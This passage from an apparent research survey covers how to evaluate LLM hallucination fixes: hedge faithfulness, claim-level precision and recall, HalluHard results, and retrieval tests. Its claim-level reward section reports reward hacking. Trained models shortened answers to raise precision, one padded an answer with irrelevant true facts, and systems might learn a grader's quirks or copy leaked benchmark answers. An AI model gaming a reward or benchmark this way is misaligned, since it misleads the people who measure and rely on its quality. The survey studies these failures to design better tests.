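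Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning. Their models write a confidence number after each sentence and earn reward when it matches the consistency of repeated answers, with further rewards for accuracy, calibration and format. The model also predicts what share of its confidence numbers will be close to the measured values. From this the researchers calculate:

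Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's faithfulness is above average, the training method multiplies the learning signal from the faithfulness reward by 1 + Z, so a faithful answer counts up to twice as much when the model also predicts its own faithfulness correctly. Another model turns the numbers into hedges in a separate step, so a company can change the style without repeating the training.

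They trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including PopQA. The table gives the averages, with faithfulness measured by a revised version of cMFG. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the same training without multiplying by 1 + Z.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
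| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Eikema and colleagues' training | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| New method, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| New method, hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

With MetaFaith prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Plots of the new method's PopQA results show a similar improvement at all levels of confidence, which adding the same hedge to every answer could not produce.

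The original Llama model's ten scores are all identical to those in *MetaFaith*, which used the older version of cMFG. If they were copied without being recalculated, part of the gain over the original model may come from the change of metric. This wouldn't affect the comparison between the new method and ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy almost as much as the new method did, so the higher accuracy has little to do with the new method.

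Other work leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the hedges in a finished answer to match a separate measure of confidence. The hedges can only be as good as that measure, and the most robust one tested requires repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. Testing such a system evaluates the whole pipeline and doesn't show whether the model itself can express its uncertainty.

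### Hedging as a learned style

A model can learn where hedges usually go without using any information about its own certainty. Yona and colleagues warn that it could simply hedge whenever the question contains a rare name. Models' answers about obscure people are less consistent, so this rule often puts hedges in the right place.

A model can appear to recognize its own uncertainty when it is only hedging answers about obscure subjects. Suppose a test has 100 questions about obscure people and 100 about famous ones, and the model's answers are unstable for 80 of the obscure people and 20 of the famous ones. If it hedges every answer about an obscure person and none about a famous one, 80 of its 100 hedges are on unstable answers. But it also hedges the 20 stable answers about obscure people and doesn't hedge the 20 unstable ones about famous people.

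The most direct test compares questions that contain equally rare names. If the model hedges stable and unstable answers about obscure people equally often, it is probably reacting to the name. The team should repeat the comparison with famous names, and with other clues such as dates and numbers. PopQA alone is a poor choice for this test, because a model trained on it can learn which of its topics usually need a hedge.

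Another test changes the model's certainty while keeping the question about the same person. The team asks the model about an obscure person, then repeats the question with a short passage that contains the answer. If the answers become stable but still include "possibly", the hedge doesn't depend on the model's certainty. Further training on the missing fact should also make the model more certain. Yona and colleagues point out that fixed training examples can teach the wrong hedges, because the right hedge changes as the model learns. A team that trains a model to hedge and later updates its knowledge should therefore run the whole test again.

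Another test is to compare two models. If model A's hedges reflect its own uncertainty, they should predict A's self-contradictions better than they predict model B's. If they predict both equally well, they may only reflect which questions are hard for most models. Yona and colleagues also mention planting a known concept in a model's activations to see whether it reports the change, and having the model play games that reward it for judging its own confidence well.

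Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model's hedges express the same confidence across subjects. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it. If the average for "probably" is 0.8 in one set of questions and 0.5 in another, users can't learn how much confidence the word expresses.

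The study tested 13 models on 11 question sets. It used a model's average confidence when using a phrase on one set to predict its confidence in new sentences with that phrase. The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 for sentences from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 for sentences from a different set. For ten of the models, the confidence that went with a phrase had a correlation of at least 0.47 with the model's accuracy on the set, so the same phrase tended to go with lower confidence on harder questions.

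Most models appeared to rank their phrases in a similar order across sets, but much of that similarity came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models could often separate hedged from unhedged answers, but their choice between hedges such as "probably" and "possibly" meant much less.

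A small prediction error can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across sets, 0.12, but nearly all its phrases went with similar confidence, so any of them would have predicted about the same value. Hedged wording is useful only if confidence differs enough between phrases.

The reinforcement-learning results show why a team should test hedges on new subjects. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered it on HaluEval from 0.54 to 0.20. The new method scored 0.85 on PopQA and 0.82 on HaluEval. Good results on new subjects still don't rule out the rare-name rule, since rare names may go with unstable answers in those subjects too.

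### Faithful but wrong

An answer can be perfectly faithful and still be false. For example, the Mistral model in the previous section always named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, so this measure wouldn't penalize it for answering without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. Eikema and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

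A mitigation can raise faithfulness by making the model repeat its errors more consistently. Suppose a model gives a wrong date without hedging in 12 of 20 answers, so its faithfulness is 0.6. If further training makes it give the same wrong date all 20 times, its faithfulness rises to 1 with no change in wording. Lowering the randomness of the sampling has the same effect, so the team should use the same sampling settings for both versions and report confidence and decisiveness separately.

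The team should therefore publish the counts of correct and wrong answers, each split into hedged and unhedged, along with the number of refusals and the faithfulness score. In the 100-question example, the selective version still gives six unhedged wrong answers, and the team needs an answer key to find them.

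## Testing long answers and answers that cite sources

A biography or a summary of case law has no single reference answer. It may contain thirty statements, most of them true, and a grader has to check each one. A mitigation can lower the number of false statements by correcting them or by making the model write less.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most evaluators use a language model to split the answer into claims that make sense on their own, search for evidence on each claim, and then use a judge model to decide whether the evidence supports it. For example, "Marie Curie came from Warsaw, studied in Paris and won three Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, and the third is false. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports, which is two-thirds here.

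The tool FActScore made this procedure popular in 2023. A later tool, SAFE, runs up to five Google searches per claim but checks the claim against only the short snippets on the results page. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE can reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote that no snippet shows. This could distort a test of a mitigation. If the modified model sticks to well-known facts, snippets will confirm more of its claims, so its measured precision will rise by more than its real precision.

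Checking claims separately is fairer to long answers, because one false claim no longer makes the whole answer count as wrong. But precision still gives every claim equal weight, even though a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet matters more than a wrong year of approval. Zhou and colleagues let a judge rate the severity of each claim's error from 0 to 1, and they can also weight each test question by its risk, from 1 to 5. A team that uses such weights should set them before it sees any answers.

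How the tool splits an answer into claims also affects the result. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 18 of them true, and then repeats the true ones in a closing summary. If the tool counts the repeats, precision rises from 90% to 95% (36 of 38). The team should remove duplicates and use the same splitting program for both versions of the model.

### How a shorter answer raises precision

Suppose the original model writes a biography with 20 claims, 18 of them true. With the mitigation, it writes five claims, all true. Precision rises from 90% to 100%, but the reader loses 13 true claims to avoid two false ones. Even deleting 15 of the original 20 claims at random would leave only true claims 55% of the time.

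Evaluators therefore also measure recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. Nobody can list every fact that belongs in a biography, so a common shortcut is to choose a number K of true claims that a full answer should have. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them:

precision = S / T

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

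The table gives F1 at K for the two biographies.

| K | 18 of 20 claims supported | 5 of 5 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The longer biography scores higher unless K is 5 or less, so the choice of K matters. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) criticize how the tool VeriScore chooses it. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers to a set of questions, which is a poor guide to how many claims a complete answer needs. It also doesn't cap recall, which can therefore exceed 100%. If a team recalculated K from the modified model's answers, a mitigation that shortened them would also lower the number of claims needed for full recall. The team should set K before the test and use the same value for the original and modified models.

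F1 at K can also reward padding an answer with claims that are probably false. When the number of true claims, S, is below K, the score equals 2S / (T + K), where T is the total number of claims. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. For example, an answer with 10 true claims out of 12 has an F1 of 0.63 at K = 20, so any extra claim with a better than 31% chance of being true helps. SimpleQA's F-score has the same weakness.

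Chen and colleagues report precision and the number of supported claims separately, and their results for two reasoning models show why both are useful. Over six sets of questions, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, with lower precision (44.7% compared with 55.0%) and fewer supported claims per answer (27.0 compared with 30.7). QwQ-32B had lower precision than Qwen-2.5-32B (38.3% compared with 51.4%) but made more supported claims (27.3 compared with 21.9), so which of those two is better depends on how much harm a false claim does.

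The matched-refusal control also works for long answers. The team ranks the claims in the original model's answer by confidence and deletes the least certain ones until it has as many claims as the modified model's answer. If the modified model gives five facts, all correct, a simpler version is to ask the original model for only the five facts it is most confident in. If those are all correct too, the mitigation has only shortened the answer.

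### Training on claim-level rewards

Reinforcement learning exposes flaws in these measures much more than prompting does, because training strengthens any behavior that raises the reward. Chen and colleagues report that models rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact is far easier to produce than an answer with fifty facts and no errors, and both have a precision of 100%.

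Rewarding detail as well led to another shortcut. When Chen and colleagues asked one model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but hardly addressed the question.

Their remedy was a reward with three parts:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

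The first part is close to precision. The second, weighted by λ, rewards detail, and the third, weighted by μ, rewards relevance and general quality. With λ = 0.01, going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds less than 0.01 to the second part. With μ = 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds about as much as ten percentage points of precision.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then trained it on the answer to each question with the highest precision. This raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 other questions. The table gives averages over the six test sets. GPT-4o made the comparisons for the last column, where 50% means that the new answers are as good as the original model's.

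| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
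| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant but not less detailed. The extra 1 in S / (T + 1) may partly explain why the answers kept their detail. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also removes much of the incentive to write very short answers, because an answer with five of five claims supported scores 0.83 and one with 18 of 20 supported scores 0.86.

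The version with precision and detail has the highest precision and 63% more supported claims than the original model, so it would score best on any test that measured only claims. Yet GPT-4o preferred the original's answers 63% of the time, and Chen and colleagues found that this version had added general facts with little bearing on the question. A test of long answers therefore needs a separate measure of relevance, which F1 at K doesn't provide.

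Their main model uses precision and relevance. It makes more supported claims than the original and half as many unsupported ones, so it is better however a team weighs the two. This is good evidence of a genuine fix, but part of the gain could come from learning what VeriScore counts as supported. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, although with different models inside it, and no person checked the answers.

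A more direct way to reward recall is to list the facts a good answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the original model answer each question eight times, checked the claims against Wikipedia and made a checklist of the important ones that were supported. During training, a judge marks each item as stated correctly, contradicted or missing. If a new answer gets six of ten facts right, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 6/10 and its precision on the checklist is 6/7. A separate model scores the truth of all claims, including those outside the checklist.

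Li and colleagues report that rewards based on FActScore consistently improved precision but reduced recall, while their own rewards gave the best F1 on Qwen models of three sizes. Because the checklist comes from the model's own answers, this training mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Such a checklist would also be a poor test of a retrieval system, which would get no credit for facts the original model never mentioned. An evaluator should have experts write the checklist or take it from a reference work.

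Rewarding only checklist coverage causes the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) notes that an answer can cover most of the requested points and still contain a lot of poor material. Its reward, FORK, is a weighted harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of an answer's units that are both correct and necessary. Suppose one answer covers nine of ten points but only 20 of its 40 units are correct and necessary, while another covers eight points and 18 of its 20 units are. With recall and precision weighted equally, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.85. The facts about immigration law would lower precision under this definition because they are true but unnecessary. However, a judge now has to decide what is necessary, which is more subjective than deciding whether a claim is true.

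### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test long answers that cite sources. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases (250), research papers (250), medical guidelines (250) and programming (200). After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

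For the first three fields, the judge checks whether the cited source exists with the details given, and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check. The judge can open web pages and PDFs, and it searches up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence.

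Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks these answers for made-up packages, imports and functions. If it finds even one, it counts the whole answer as a hallucination.

To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three fields and checked five claims from each answer. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models they tested with and without web search. The rates in the first three rows are percentages of claims, while those in the fourth are percentages of answers, so the average mixes two units.

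| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, but nearly all of the drop came from research and medicine. Opus's rate on programming rose by 3.3 points, and GPT's rate on legal questions rose by 2.1. Both rises are small enough to be chance, especially since answers from the same conversation aren't independent. Still, a team that saw only the averages might assume search had helped with everything.

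HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* also lists Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search as the strongest systems, with hallucination rates of roughly 30%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the figures are more useful for seeing which errors search removes than for judging current systems.

On research questions, the share of claims whose reference failed fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus, while the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* says that content errors fell much less, which is true in proportion (65% compared with 82%) but not in percentage points (54.4 compared with 31.6). The two kinds of failure overlap, since an invented paper can't support a claim, but combining these figures with the overall rates gives three groups that don't overlap.

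| Research questions | Reference failed | Reference correct, content unsupported | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, both models nearly always cited real papers. But almost half of GPT's claims still had a real source that didn't support them, about as many as without search. These errors are hard for users to notice because the link works and the title looks right.

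The kind of source may explain much of the difference between the models. Fan and colleagues observed that GPT cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so GPT may often have cited papers it had not read in full. Each model also used its own company's search tool, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the search tool.

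Before using HalluHard to test a mitigation, a team should consider four weaknesses.

To check the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours assessing only about 120 claims from ten answers about research. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. With so few claims, the lead over SAFE is only about seven verdicts. The check didn't cover law or medicine.

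Checking a fixed number of claims per answer, which Fan and colleagues argue keeps models comparable, stops long answers from dominating the average, but short answers can still score higher. The biography with 18 true claims out of 20 would still score 90%, and the five-claim one 100%. Counting all supported claims requires the full answers. Totals matter because the number of false claims can rise while the hallucination rate stays the same. On legal questions, more reasoning left Opus's rate at about 45% but raised the number of different sources it cited from 734 to 1,073. If its answers also made more claims in total, users received more false ones.

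The judge extracts only claims that come with a reference, so a model can improve its score by citing less. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and cites sources for 16 of them, and the sources support 12. If a mitigation removes the four bad citations but leaves the claims in place, the share of cited claims with support rises from 75% to 100%, while the share of all claims with support stays at 60%. A team should report both shares.

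The follow-up questions depend on the earlier answers, so two versions of a model get different questions from the second turn on, and the team can't compare their answers in pairs. To keep the questions the same, the team can save the original model's conversations and have both versions answer the saved follow-ups. It should also run full conversations, because errors can carry over. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later, and on the cited tasks, hallucination rates rose with each turn. A mitigation that removes an error from the first answer may also prevent later errors, which the team would miss if it used only the saved conversations.

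### Did the search find the fact, and did the model use it?

A single hallucination rate doesn't show whether a retrieval system failed to find the evidence or the model failed to use it. Distinguishing these failures requires checking whether the retrieved text contains the needed fact. Searching for the answer's words isn't enough, because a page can contain the name KVOS-TV without the fact that it was the first US station to show *To Serve and Protect*.

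Suppose a system answers 500 questions with these results.

| Retrieved text | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the fact | 340 | 45 | 15 | 400 |
| Lacks the fact | 15 | 55 | 30 | 100 |
| All questions | 355 | 100 | 45 | 500 |

In 45 of the 100 errors, the search had given the model the fact it needed. If the search always found the fact, and the model answered the additional questions as accurately as the 400 where the search already succeeded, it would still make about 56 errors. Better search alone can't reduce the errors much below that. The true number would probably be a little higher, since questions on which the search fails may be harder to answer even with the right page.

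The 340 correct answers don't prove that the model used the text, because it may have known many of the facts already. Asking the same questions without documents shows how many it knew. For the rest of the analysis, the team should skip the search and supply its own documents, so that it knows exactly what the model has read.

| Documents supplied | Desired response | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
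| A passage with the answer | Gives the answer and cites the passage | Is wrong or refuses despite the evidence |
| The same passage among nine irrelevant ones | The same | Misses the answer or cites the wrong passage |
| A passage on the subject that lacks the answer | Answers from memory and says so, or refuses | Cites the passage for something it doesn't say |
| Passages on unrelated subjects | The same as with no documents | Gets questions wrong that it could answer before |
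| A passage with the answer changed | Depends on the task | Repeats the change without mentioning a conflict |

For the last row, the team could replace KVOS-TV with KING-TV throughout the passage. "KING-TV" would then be correct in a summary of the passage but false as an answer to a question about the world. In the second case, a model that has learned the correct fact should point out the conflict. The team should run this test separately on facts the model reliably recalls and facts it doesn't, because a model can't detect a conflict with a fact it never learned.

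A mitigation often reduces one of these failures while increasing another. An instruction to rely only on the documents will probably reduce false citations when the answer is missing, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat the changed fact. A test that supplies only good passages won't reveal that harm.

A method that rewrites a finished answer to agree with retrieved text needs to be tested under the same conditions, because the cardiology study found that such corrections can make true claims false.

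The judge should not depend on the same search results as the system. If both rely on the same incorrect web page, the system repeats the error and the judge marks it correct. A person should look for independent evidence for a sample of claims. The team should also block pages that reproduce the benchmark's questions and answers, because a system that finds one can copy the answers.

### Better search or a better model

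Many updates change the search tool and the model together. Published benchmarks can give a first idea of which part is weak. The table shows scores from the FACTS Leaderboard, as reported in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

| Model | Supplied documents | Closed-book | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
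| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Gemini leads Claude by 46 points on closed-book questions but by only 11 with search and 7 with supplied documents. A closed-book test is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work with retrieval. Because the three tests use different questions, the difference between a model's closed-book and search scores doesn't measure the effect of search.

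To measure that effect, the team needs to save the documents that the old and new systems retrieve for each question, then test each model with each set. Suppose this produces the following numbers of correct answers to 500 questions.

| | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the original system | 300 | 330 |
| Documents from the new system | 350 | 390 |

With the original documents, the modified model gives 30 more correct answers, and this gain must come from the model. With the original model, the new documents add 50. The full update adds 90, 10 more than the two gains together, perhaps because the modified model uses good documents better. If the modified model had scored 300 with the original documents and 350 with the new ones, the whole gain would have come from the search, and the company could have kept its old model. The team should make the same table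 for wrong answers, because a new model may give more correct answers only because it refuses less.

In systems where the model writes its own search queries, a better model may also find better documents. Testing with the saved documents separates how well a system finds information from how well it reads it, but doesn't show why the new system finds more. To check whether its queries are the reason, the team can let both models write queries for the same search tool and count how often the results contain the needed fact. The team should run both sets of queries on the same day, since web pages and search rankings change.
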